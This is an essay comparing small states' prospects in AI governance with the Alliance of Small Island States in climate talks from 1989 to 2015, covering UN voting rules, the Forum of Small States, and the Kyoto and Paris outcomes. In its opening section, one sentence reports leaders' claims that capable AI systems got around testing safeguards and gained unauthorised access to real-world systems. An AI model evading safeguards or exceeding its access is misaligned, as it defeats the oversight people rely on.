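# Small states and AI governance, compared with the small-island bloc in climate talks

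## What small states are and how they can influence larger ones

Small states are, by a common rule of thumb, countries with about 10 million people or fewer. They make up more than half of the members of the United Nations. Almost none of them builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, which also affect other countries. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that "the risks from AI do not remain confined behind borders," as reported in AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

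Countries that do not build frontier AI still face risks from it, and climate change is the nearest precedent for whether they can affect those risks. Small island states emit very little greenhouse gas but stand to lose a great deal from warming, and since 1990 they have negotiated over it as a bloc, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). However, AI and climate change may differ in ways that matter for the comparison.

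Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale because people misuse it or lose control of it. Heads of government now discuss this risk openly. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from Norway, Singapore, Kenya and elsewhere wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

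### Who counts as small

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a small state. *Small States Reconsidered*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, links the category's origin to the Treaty of Chaumont, the 1814 alliance against Napoleon, when diplomats worked out who the great powers were and every other state was small by default. Later writers tried to define smallness directly, by population or by how a country sees itself, but their definitions vary widely. In *Small states, great power*, the political scientist Tom Long (2017) points out that some studies of small states have included Turkey and Spain, while others have looked only at island microstates. He calls the numerical cut-offs seemingly arbitrary, and it is hard to disagree, since a country's foreign policy does not change just because its population reaches ten million.

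Long prefers to define a small state as the weaker side of a relationship, which means a state can be small on one issue and not on another. On that view, Germany is arguably a small state in frontier AI, and Panama is not one in shipping. This is probably the better theory, but it doesn't produce the list of countries needed to count votes. The practical solution is to call a state small if it qualifies for membership in the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal grouping at the UN. Even that boundary is unclear, since Papua New Guinea, which has somewhat more than 10 million people, appears among the FOSS countries quoted in the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), a guide that IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, compiled with Rwanda.

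Small island developing states (SIDS) are a narrower group, a UN category for island and low-lying coastal developing countries. Governments have recognised these countries' particular vulnerabilities since the Earth Summit of 1992, as AOSIS leaders recalled in a recent declaration. The UN list includes Suriname, which is on the South American mainland. A second part of the list covers 20 territories and associated states, such as Bermuda and Niue, that are not UN members and so have no vote in the General Assembly. Singapore is both a small state and a SIDS, while Switzerland is only a small state.

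### How the UN decides

Small states like the General Assembly because Article 18 of the Charter of the United Nations gives each member one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Most questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds.

The UN has 193 members. If all of them vote, a simple majority is 97 and two thirds is 129. The Forum of Small States (FOSS) has 108 members. Voting together, they could pass an ordinary resolution on AI without any large country's support, but they would fall 21 votes short of the two thirds needed for one that the General Assembly treated as a matter of peace and security.

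If small states won a vote in the UN General Assembly, they would mostly get a recommendation. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss nearly anything and recommend action to members or to the Security Council, but its resolutions do not bind the countries they address. Only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Assembly does approve the UN's budget and can set up subsidiary bodies, so a majority can create a scientific panel or a yearly meeting on AI, though it cannot order a government to regulate a company.

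In practice the Assembly avoids voting. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, puts the share of resolutions that pass by consensus at roughly 80%. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) gives 72% for what was then the most recent session. According to the UN guide, a country that voted against a non-binding text is unlikely to carry it out, so delegates prefer to negotiate until nobody objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a state can let a text through and still record its reservations, but it gives large states much more say over the wording than their single vote would suggest.

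A treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that choose to join, and a great power that dislikes one can stay out. Environmental negotiators often agree first on a framework convention, which sets out principles and institutions, and leave the detailed duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, notes that the law has no fixed definition or model for these treaties. The approach is attractive because states will often accept general terms long before they would accept a number or a deadline, but they may never agree on those specifics. The best-known framework convention is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992.

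Treaty talks usually run on consensus too, and the climate convention shows how it can constrain them much more than it does the Assembly. The convention's members needed rules of procedure, including a rule on when they could vote. Before their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, oil exporters wanted to make sure that nobody could adopt a protocol over their objection. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* quotes two lawyers writing at the time, who said Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were determined to keep their ability to block any strong agreement. The conference could not settle the point, and a UNFCCC document from the period records that the parties would apply all the draft rules except rule 42, on voting. They never agreed on that rule, and SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, still lists consensus as the rule for every decision.

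An objector in the General Assembly can force a vote but then lose it, while an objector in the climate talks can usually stop the decision. Long observes that where an organisation requires or strongly prefers unanimity, even one small member can stop or modify what great powers want. But blocking only preserves the status quo, so it helps a country that wants to keep selling oil much more than one that wants other countries to burn less of it or foreign AI companies to be more careful.

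### The Forum of Small States

Singapore's ambassador to the UN in New York, Chew Tai Soo, decided to start the Forum of Small States (FOSS) in 1992 because big countries had many groupings and small ones had few, as the diplomat Tommy Koh recalls in Asia News Network's *New book edited by Tommy Koh shows how small states punch above*. *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Barbados and Cabo Verde as co-founders. The group began with 16 members, according to *The Geopolitical Space* on SG101, a Singapore government site, and Singapore has chaired it ever since. At its 30th anniversary, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) said the group was founded on the view that small countries had to support multilateralism because the alternative was "might is right".

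FOSS now has 108 members from every region and income level, including Switzerland and Timor-Leste. Besides New York, it has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. Singapore describes it as informal and non-ideological, and its activities fit that description. Members meet several times a year to exchange views and hear from guests, including the UN Secretary-General at the 20th anniversary. Singapore invites ambassadors on study visits (147 ambassadors from 85 countries by 2025) and pays for a technical training programme. Since 2022, a branch called Digital FOSS has run similar activities for officials who work on digital policy, and the AI Playbook came out of it.

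The forum is also a useful place for candidates to seek votes. Election to a non-permanent seat on the Security Council requires two thirds of the Assembly, and the forum's members have 108 votes. In *Welcome remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong*, Singapore's then prime minister, Lee (2019), told a FOSS reception that members were chairing five of the Assembly's six Main Committees that year, and that many small states hoped to serve on the Council.

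FOSS does not negotiate. Accounts of its original purpose differ a little. UN News' *Ban praises contribution of small States to global peace and development* (2012) describes a platform for small states to "discuss and foster common positions", whereas Singapore's own descriptions mention only discussing common concerns. In practice, FOSS has kept to discussion. The best evidence is from 2023, when some members wanted to bargain together over a UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. Fifty-five of them formed a separate Small States Group, rather than using FOSS, to push what Singapore's ministry calls "middle-ground positions".

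Even in this smaller group, countries choose whether to join each statement. In July 2025, 43 countries aligned themselves with a statement on the Pact by the Small States Group (2025), and two months later the group listed 52 behind a statement on reviewing UN mandates. The statements tend to ask for things that seem unlikely to harm any small state. Speaking for the group on UN reform, for example, Singapore's ambassador, Gafoor (2025), asked for respect for the UN Charter, a more efficient organisation and faster delivery on promises already made.

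AI could easily divide small states more than climate change does. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that Amazon's cloud business is investing another S$12 billion in Singapore by 2028 and that Google, Meta and Microsoft have based AI research in Dublin. Strict limits on frontier developers would cost Singapore and Ireland something but would cost Tuvalu very little.

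### Where a small state's power comes from

Long starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Because this definition is about effects, a country with few soldiers and a tiny economy can still have power if it has other resources and a way to use them. Long sorts the resources of small states into three kinds.

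One source of influence is an asset the state itself has, which Long calls particular-intrinsic power. Even while the United States controlled the Panama Canal, Panama used its position as the territory underneath to bring about major changes in US policy, although that took nearly a decade. The other side has to need the asset, and the influence it gives rarely reaches far beyond the asset itself. The RSIS commentary makes a comparable case for AI: Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables, and a larger power would lose a lot by bullying a country so embedded in the industry. That seems right, but this protection does not necessarily let Singapore make OpenAI or the Chinese government change course.

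A small state can also use the power of a large ally (derivative power). In one of Long's examples, Portugal used its influence with branches of the US military to pursue wider aims in Washington. This can work because an issue that is vital to the small state may matter little to the large one, which will sometimes give way because it has no strong reason not to. The method suits specific requests, but Long thinks it impractical for a small state to try to change a great power's overall disposition. The small state also loses some control over the outcome once the ally takes up the cause.

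Small states gain collective power by acting with other weak states through votes, institutions and shared norms. A coalition of small and medium-sized countries won the creation of the International Criminal Court over the objections of large ones, though nearly two thirds of the world's people live in countries that have not joined. Long expects a great power to override a coalition of small states when its fundamental interests are at stake, at least in the near term. The coalition does better when the larger states' interests are vague, because it can then help to define them. It is unclear how vague the interests of the US and China in frontier AI still are, but this probably affects the reach of collective power more than the number of small states does.

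Long wrote in 2017 that it was a good moment in history to be a small state, citing an open trading order and borders protected by norms and US policy. In a 2026 speech, Balakrishnan described a world in which size and coercion increasingly settle outcomes, which he called a "clear and present danger" to smaller states. If he is right, all these methods have become harder to use.

### Being heard, changing a text, changing conduct

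Claims that small states "have influence" often run together three quite different achievements.

Being heard means being admitted to discussions and having others take note. This is a problem for small states on AI, and the Playbook warns that global discussion of AI norms may not take adequate account of their views and circumstances. A seat on a panel or a speaking slot at a summit partly addresses this, and large states give up almost nothing by granting either.

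Changing a text means getting a resolution, declaration or treaty to include words it otherwise would not. This is harder, because somebody usually has to give something up, even if only a preferred phrase.

Changing conduct means getting a government or company to act differently. A frontier AI developer might delay a release or let outside evaluators test a model it would otherwise have kept to itself, or a government might pass a law requiring it to do either. This is power in Dahl's sense, and the word "leverage" is best kept for it rather than for getting wording into a text.

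Small states can speak in negotiations, change the text, and change what governments do, but any of these can happen without the others. States can speak at every meeting without affecting the document, or win a strong paragraph in a resolution that nobody carries out. Texts sometimes change conduct later by shifting what governments regard as normal, but Long describes this as a long-term proposition for small states, and frontier AI may develop too quickly for them to wait years.

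Influence on conduct is also the hardest of the three to prove. Crediting a small state with a great power's decision requires showing that the great power would not have made it anyway. Long makes this point about borrowed power, but it applies generally. Researchers can often compare drafts of a text to see who proposed which words. Governments and companies leave no such record when they decide to hold back a model or tighten a rule, and they usually have several reasons at once.

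## How island states formed a climate bloc, 1989–1997

In 1987 high waves flooded Malé, the capital of the Maldives, and the UN General Assembly called for help with the country's coastal defences. By then scientists were warning that a warmer climate would raise sea levels, and leaders of low-lying countries began to ask publicly whether their countries would survive. At the 1988 meeting of the South Pacific Forum, the region's association of governments, President Ieremia Tabai of Kiribati told reporters that his country might be gone in 50 to 60 years if the scientists were right.

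In November 1989 the Maldives hosted a Small States Conference on Sea Level Rise, with delegates from the Pacific, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean. Their Malé Declaration called for talks on a climate convention to start as soon as possible, and they set up an Action Group to coordinate a joint approach. Australia helped pay for the conference (Morgan, Carter and Manoa 2024, *Leading from the Frontline*). Its government, then close to the islands, also funded sea-level monitoring stations across the Pacific and supported cutting emissions by 20% from 1988 levels by 2005. The island coalition soon lost this rich country's support.

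A year later, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, 24 states founded AOSIS. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, credit the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago with leading them. The bloc formed before talks on a climate convention began. The General Assembly created the negotiating committee in December 1990, and it first met in February 1991.

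The island states set up little formal organisation. Robert Van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, became the first chair, and whichever country held the chair usually submitted the group's papers. Members reached positions mostly by consulting one another. *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025) reports that the alliance still has no formal charter, fixed budget or permanent secretariat. The loose structure let the group start quickly, since nobody had to ratify anything or agree on dues, but it probably also made the group depend heavily on a few capable ambassadors.

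### How the bloc worked

AOSIS put its positions in writing early. SPREP's *Comparison of the AOSIS objectives* refers to an AOSIS policy statement of 7 February 1991, the month the talks opened. In June Vanuatu submitted the group's outline for a whole treaty, *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991). It opened with the danger to the existence of low-lying countries and called for immediate action under the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before the science is certain. In December AOSIS proposed insurance against sea-level rise. Betzold and colleagues describe a first-mover advantage over other groups, which makes sense because a delegation that arrives with a text chooses what the others have to amend.

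Few island governments could have managed this alone. Many sent one or two people to talks where several meetings ran at once. Betzold and colleagues counted 67 delegates from AOSIS countries on the official lists for the first conference of the UNFCCC's members, in Berlin in 1995. That was about two per country, and no country had more than five, but together they made up nearly 9% of all government delegates. At a working session in August 1997, four months before the Kyoto conference, AOSIS countries averaged about one and a half delegates each. Between 1995 and 2005, AOSIS also submitted more papers as a group than its members did separately or with other countries.

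The island states also had outside legal help. In 1991, the Centre for International Environmental Law published a briefing document in London, *The Alliance of Small Island States*, for AOSIS delegates to the treaty talks. It is hard to tell how much of the islands' drafting outside lawyers did, but Betzold and colleagues note that the most active island delegations in later years tended to be those that had invited skilled outsiders to join them.

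Island diplomats could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, instead of producing their own research. Every government had helped to set up the IPCC, and in 1990 it had reported that people on atolls could lose much of their beaches and farmland. *Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995) records that Samoa's delegate, speaking for AOSIS in Berlin, called a 20% cut a small first step towards the 60–80% that scientists thought necessary to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The islands' opponents also cited science. Russia said that the islands' proposal lacked a significant scientific basis, Saudi Arabia wanted to wait for the IPCC's next report, and Kuwait quoted one of the IPCC's own working groups.

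The members also kept to one main demand, that industrial countries cut their emissions and developing countries take on no new duties. None of the islands had to pay for this, so it was fairly easy to agree on. Their interests differed on other issues (Singapore cared about shipping fuel and Papua New Guinea about its forests), but these differences caused more trouble later, when the agenda had grown.

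The demand also suited the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, apart from the oil exporters among its members. The islands belonged to the G77 and preferred to speak through it, but they would not wait for it to agree. During the convention talks, Ghana was to deliver a G77 statement on commitments, which AOSIS had hoped to join. The G77 could not agree on one, so AOSIS submitted its own, politely expressing regret and praising the G77's chairman.

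### What the islands won in the convention

AOSIS asked for the convention that governments signed at Rio in 1992 to include targets to limit industrial countries' emissions and a fund, paid for by those countries, to compensate for damage from climate change. The United States opposed targets, and the industrial countries accepted only an aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention did not mention compensation.

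Even so, Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian (1999), in *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, called the convention "a singular triumph" for the islands. They were not neutral, since Van Lierop had chaired the group and John Ashe had negotiated for it. Their verdict looks far too generous on emissions, though they have a better case on recognition. Article 4.8, quoted in Ourbak and Magnan (2017), *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, requires members to consider the needs of developing countries that climate change harms, and small island countries are listed first among the examples.

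But the list is long, and its item (h) covers countries that depend on fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela relied on that item in 1995 when they recorded reservations about the Berlin decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks. The negotiators had recognised countries that feared rising seas as well as those worried about their oil sales, which suggests that they could grant recognition without conceding much.

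The islands' seat on the Bureau, the small committee of officers that runs the conference, mattered more. Until then, the UN's five regional groups had shared all the places. In Berlin each region nominated two members and AOSIS nominated one, Samoa. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) records that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia objected, saying they had asked for a seat for the oil exporters too. They did not get one. Antigua and Barbuda held one of the Latin American and Caribbean places, so AOSIS members had two of the eleven seats.

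The special seat rests on rule 22 of the conference's still unadopted rules of procedure. It means that island diplomats are present when officers decide how the conference will run. Small islands later used the seat as a precedent to claim places on other climate bodies.

### The draft protocol and Kyoto

AOSIS wrote the first draft protocol to the convention. According to Morgan and colleagues, Nauru prepared the original text. Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador, Annette des Iles, sent it to the convention's secretariat on 20 September 1994. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994) reproduces it in full. The core of the draft is Article 3, which would have required each industrial country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to at least 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. Developing countries would have taken on no targets unless they volunteered.

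The date of the letter mattered because the convention required the secretariat to send any proposed protocol to all members at least six months before the conference that was to adopt it. The Berlin conference would open on 28 March 1995, so the deadline was 28 September 1994. The secretariat sent out the islands' text on 21 September, a week early. Governments could still refuse to adopt the draft in Berlin, but not on the grounds that it had arrived too late.

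Within two days, Germany's environment ministry welcomed the islands' initiative and offered "further elements" for such a protocol, in a letter that the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee circulated. The German paper proposed holding industrial countries' emissions at 1990 levels by 2000 and making ambitious cuts afterwards. It gave no figure for those cuts but mentioned in a footnote that AOSIS had proposed 20%.

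Germany's paper supported the islands, but it also suggested that some "more advanced developing countries" should limit the growth of their emissions. The G77 rejected this idea. According to India Environment Portal's *Hedging on commitments* (1997), the United States and Australia took it up to avoid the islands' proposal.

When des Iles presented the draft in New York in February 1995, Argentina, Fiji, Colombia, Mauritius, Chile, Malaysia and Bolivia supported it, according to *INC-11 Highlights* (1995). China called protocol negotiations premature, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait urged caution. The Philippines, speaking for the G77, thought that improvements could wait for a better time. The islands had persuaded many governments at least to say that existing commitments were inadequate, but they had not won over the G77, their own bloc.

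In Berlin, India, which had previously opposed negotiating a protocol, drafted a decision to start the negotiations. The G77 deadlocked over the draft, so India called a separate meeting without the oil exporters. Seventy-two developing countries, known as the Green Group, backed a text that they had worked on with environmental campaigners. The EU sent comments, and delegates agreed to negotiate from the Green Group's paper. Morgan and colleagues write that both India and China built on the AOSIS text. The Bulletin's reports from the conference support this for India, but according to them, China still insisted that most states were not ready.

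The last session began at 11 pm on the final Thursday. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, went back and forth between a room of developing countries and a room of rich ones until they agreed at six in the morning. No AOSIS delegate was present for these talks, and the islands complained about it afterwards. The resulting Berlin Mandate declared existing commitments inadequate and started negotiations, due to finish in 1997, on targets for industrial countries. Governments would consider the AOSIS draft "along with other proposals". AOSIS called the decision weak, but the United States liked it enough to propose its name.

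Two and a half years of negotiation followed. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), an eyewitness history for the UN, lists the chairs of the working groups. Evans King of Trinidad and Tobago, and then Ashe of Antigua and Barbuda, led the group on the existing duties of all countries. The group on emission targets had chairs from Brazil, Sweden and finally Argentina. Islanders therefore had real standing in the process, but they did not chair the talks on emission targets, which they cared about most.

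The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 differed from the islands' draft in more than the headline figure.

| | AOSIS draft, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 1990 levels | At least 20% | At least 5% |
| Who makes it | Each industrial country | Industrial countries as a whole, with a separate target for each |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide first, targets for others to follow | Six gases counted together |
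| Deadline | 2005 | Average of 2008–2012 |
| Entry into force | 30 ratifications | 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |

The islands got about a quarter of the emissions cut they had asked for, and several years later than they had asked. The two texts counted different gases, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

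The rules for entry into force, in the last row of the table, also mattered. Small states could have supplied most of the 30 ratifications that the AOSIS draft required, but the protocol could then have taken effect without binding any large emitter. Kyoto's rule required large emitters to join, which gave each of them bargaining power. *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) reports that the countries that had ratified by then accounted for 43.9% of industrial countries' emissions, and that the protocol's fate depended on Russia, which accounted for another 17.9%. The protocol entered into force in 2005.

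### Influence or coincidence

Most scholars of the period think the islands had far more influence than their size would suggest. W. J. Davis argued in 1996 that their impact on climate policy was "profound and continuing". Betzold and colleagues summarise his four reasons: the islands' cause was just, the best available science supported it, the common threat kept them united, and Van Lierop led them skilfully.

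Davis's four factors are plausible, but they don't explain much about why the islands won some things and lost others. The islands failed to get targets in 1992 and got a mandate to negotiate them in 1995, though their cause, the science and their unity had changed little. Van Lierop's leadership may help to explain the early years, but Trinidad and Tobago was acting for the group by the time of the draft protocol. The biggest change between the February and April meetings of 1995 was in India's position. Perhaps the islands' case helped to persuade India, but the four factors do not show that it did.

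Betzold (2010), in *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, argues that a party with little power of its own can draw on outside sources, much as small states borrow power from allies in Tom Long's account. AOSIS did this by appealing to common interests (warming would harm everyone eventually), raising moral concerns, and following the rules. The appeal to procedure is the easiest to check, since the deadline and the dates of the letters are on record. Betzold concludes that the islands shaped the talks much more than one would predict from the distribution of power.

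That comparison can overstate the islands' influence. If microstates are predicted to get nothing, every outcome they like looks like influence, even where a large state wanted the same thing for its own reasons, as some did. Several European governments had sought targets and timetables since before Rio. Germany based its 1994 paper on a position it had presented at the previous negotiating session, weeks before the islands submitted their draft. The islands also borrowed the 20% figure, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin traces to the "Toronto target", named after a 1988 conference in Canada. Australia had supported much the same number while it was still on good terms with the islands.

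A result is better evidence of the islands' influence if few others wanted it. Hardly anyone else had a reason to want a special seat for the islands on the Bureau, and two oil exporters objected to it, so the seat is good evidence. The same goes for the islands' place at the top of the list in Article 4.8. The compensation fund suggests the limits of their influence, since the islands wanted it, the countries that would have paid for it did not, and it failed.

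AOSIS's influence on the Kyoto target is much harder to judge. Betzold argues that the AOSIS draft made weaker proposals "politically unacceptable", including the American proposal to stabilise emissions rather than reduce them. That could be right, since the United States eventually accepted a cut. But the EU wanted a 15% cut by 2010 and the United States wanted none, so one would expect a bargain between them to land near the final figure of 5%, whether or not the islands had asked for 20%.

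The islands more likely affected the agenda and its timing. They were the only governments to submit a complete legal text before the deadline. The Bulletin reports that the question of a protocol was central from then on, and that many journalists and campaigners came to Berlin believing the conference would fail if it did not at least start negotiations. Germany might have forced the issue without AOSIS, but its proposal would have come with demands on developing countries, and India seems unlikely to have persuaded 72 of them to support it.

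None of this did much to change how governments acted if they thought cutting emissions would be costly. Australia, for example, was the islands' neighbour and had once agreed with them. Fossil fuel exporters and other industries lobbied hard, and by the Berlin conference Australia was opposing binding cuts. Island leaders tried to change the mind of its prime minister, John Howard, at the South Pacific Forum in September 1997. The meeting was bitter and ran over time, and the leaders settled for a statement that urged governments to "consider fully" the AOSIS draft while accepting that their approaches would differ. Howard said the fear that islands could disappear was exaggerated. At Kyoto, Australia obtained a target that let its emissions rise by 8%, but Howard's government later refused to ratify the protocol.

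The United States was the largest emitter at the time. During the Kyoto talks, its Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that required emission cuts without similar commitments from developing countries. The islands had built their coalition on the opposite principle. The United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001.

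## How the 1.5°C limit entered the Paris Agreement, 2006–2018

The Kyoto Protocol set targets only up to 2012, so governments began talks on what should follow soon after it took effect in 2005. These talks were harder for the island states than those of the 1990s because the United States had left the protocol and the agenda had grown to include forests, carbon markets and shipping, on which AOSIS members disagreed. The island states still got their own proposal, a 1.5°C limit on warming since pre-industrial times, into the Paris Agreement of 2015, the climate treaty that followed Kyoto.

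### Whether the alliance held together

In 2012 Betzold and colleagues tested whether the longer agenda had split AOSIS. They recorded who had signed each of the 176 written submissions that the group or its members had made to the UNFCCC since 1995, and counted keywords in them. They also coded the delegate lists of 16 meetings and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports from December 2007 to December 2009 on who spoke about what. They interviewed delegates to help interpret the results.

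The share of references that came from AOSIS as a group, rather than from members on their own or with other countries, fell sharply after 2005.

| Period | Group's share of references to cutting emissions | Group's share of references to adapting to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Between 2001 and 2005, only four members submitted their own views on cutting emissions. In the last period, 23 did, and Tuvalu accounted for 21% of the references.

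AOSIS members mostly repeated the group's position, though they appeared divided. AOSIS wanted industrial countries to cut their emissions by at least 40% by 2020. Most members asked for the same, and the Maldives asked for 45%. Betzold and colleagues concluded that the alliance had stayed tightly coordinated. A Samoan delegate told them that his country deliberately gave Tuvalu space to speak because people would listen to Tuvalu more.

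AOSIS members disagreed over how to fund forest protection. In 2005 Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed paying developing countries to reduce deforestation. Papua New Guinea, Guyana, Suriname, Belize and several other AOSIS members wanted to earn the money through carbon markets, while Tuvalu wanted a scheme outside them. AOSIS never made a group submission on the subject. Shipping fuel caused a smaller split. In October 2009 Singapore, which has one of the world's large ports, proposed that the UN's shipping and aviation agencies take the lead on emissions from those industries. Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the climate convention to guide the rules.

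Members were also better able to act alone by then. AOSIS countries sent 638 delegates to the 2009 Copenhagen conference, nearly ten times as many as they sent to Berlin in 1995. Papua New Guinea alone sent 82. Other countries' delegations grew even faster, so the AOSIS share of all delegates fell from about 9% to 6%.

The study relies on countries' public statements, so it can't show how hard members argued in private before agreeing. Its keyword counts also give a lot of weight to countries that write long papers. There is good evidence that members wanted much the same emission cuts from other countries. They disagreed mainly where a rule would bring money to some of them or impose costs on others.

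### The demand reaches Copenhagen

Before the islands asked for 1.5°C, the usual limit in climate politics was 2°C. European ministers had chosen that figure in 1996 after considering the IPCC's second assessment, according to *Turning up the heat* (Climate Analytics, 2015), an account by an adviser to St Lucia.

In 2008 AOSIS commissioned research on the effects of 2°C of warming from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, to help it decide whether to seek a stricter limit. Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target* quotes Tuvalu's former negotiator, who said the work made it clear that going above 2°C would be disastrous for his country. This was a case against 2°C more than for 1.5°C in particular. Cointe and Guillemot's *A history of the 1.5°C target* (2023) traces the lower figure to the negotiations and describes scientists as taking it up afterwards.

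The islands coined the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" to publicise their demand, and a few weeks before the Copenhagen conference the Maldives government held a cabinet meeting underwater. At the conference, Tuvalu called for the limit along with other island states and African countries. China and India did not support it, and critics blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing countries. By one account of the final hours, Chinese delegates wanted to remove 1.5°C from the text, and Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, objected that they were asking his country to go extinct.

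The Copenhagen Accord made 2°C the goal and promised to consider 1.5°C later. AOSIS members disagreed on whether to accept it. The Maldives, the Marshall Islands, Barbados, Belize and Singapore wanted to carry the accord's contents into the official negotiations, with improvements. Tuvalu and Cuba strongly opposed it. One AOSIS delegate told Betzold and colleagues that some members may have felt betrayed when others associated themselves with the accord.

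The promise to consider 1.5°C proved useful. At the next conference, in Cancún in 2010, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal but also agreed to review whether it was strict enough, based on the best available science and with specific reference to 1.5°C. The islands accepted 2°C although they thought it was too high. The review committed the large emitters to very little, but it gave AOSIS an official reason to keep bringing up 1.5°C. In a later text, AOSIS specified that the review would require data on the effects of both 1.5°C and 2°C.

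### The expert review

The review's main scientific exercise was the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015 where scientists answered governments' questions. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records that 53 experts gave 60 presentations and governments asked roughly 260 questions. Of the more than 70 experts who took part, 30 came from the IPCC. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss scientist, and Zou Ji of China ran the dialogue and wrote the report.

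Governments argued at the first meeting about what evidence should count. The AOSIS representative asked for an assessment of the risks at different levels of warming, including 1.5°C, and wanted to use regional research because the IPCC's reports often had little on small countries. Switzerland's representative warned against cherry-picking and said the IPCC should be the foundation. The European Union's representative described the risks between 1°C and 2°C as manageable through adaptation, and another participant asked whether he meant manageable for the world or for particular regions.

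Few researchers had studied a world at 1.5°C, so the IPCC's experts had to improvise. They counted each step up their risk scale, such as from "very low" to "low", as one unit. Going from 1.5°C to 2°C added half a unit on average across the key risks they examined, though the difference was larger for some places and systems. At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, and sea-level rise might stay below one metre.

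Fischlin and Zou concluded that governments should stop treating 2°C as a guardrail below which all warming is safe. They preferred to call it a "defence line" and suggested keeping warming as far below it as possible. They acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. The lower limit would cost more and depend more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. One way to do this, growing crops for energy and burying the carbon, could compete with food production.

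The report therefore gave the islands strong support against 2°C and weaker support for their own limit of 1.5°C. When governments discussed the report in Bonn in June 2015, AOSIS (2015) proposed conclusions that would have noted the existing damage "with grave concern". Saudi Arabia led the opposition, supported by China and India. Yeo (2015), in *In-depth*, reported that the Saudi delegation raised procedural points, including the legal status of paper and digital documents, but that few people believed these were its real concerns. Oil and gas made up about half of the Saudi economy. China and India worried that a stricter limit would restrict poorer countries' growth.

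Because the climate talks run on consensus, these few objectors could block the rest. After two weeks in Bonn, negotiators agreed on two short sentences that acknowledged the report and postponed further discussion until Paris. Saudi Arabia and China also got the words "final and factual" removed from the description of the report. Fischlin advised supporters of 1.5°C not to push too hard, in case they lost it forever. Even the UN's climate secretariat seemed to regard 2°C as settled. When Belize submitted a national pledge that called for 1.5°C, the secretariat wrote in its announcement that the Paris deal would keep warming below 2°C, as Common Dreams (2015) pointed out.

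In the first week of the Paris conference, Saudi Arabia and India kept any reference to the expert report out of the proposed agreement. St Lucia's minister, James Fletcher, said his officials had come back "distraught" (King, *Saudi Arabia, India quash UN study warning of 2C dangers*). The formal review had failed to produce a recommendation.

*1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas 2016) credits the 1.5°C goal mainly to the expert dialogue. That seems too strong, since opponents had twice kept the dialogue's findings out of the decision. But the review agreed in Cancún did keep 1.5°C on the agenda until Paris, and the dialogue let the islands cite a UN report instead of their own fears. The report had also suggested keeping warming "well below" 2°C, and those words appear in the final agreement.

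### The High Ambition Coalition

Support for 1.5°C grew quickly in Paris. France and Germany wanted the agreement to mention it, and Climate Analytics counted 114 governments in favour by halfway through the conference. This was a clear majority, but it could not force the large emitters to stop objecting, as the islands needed them to.

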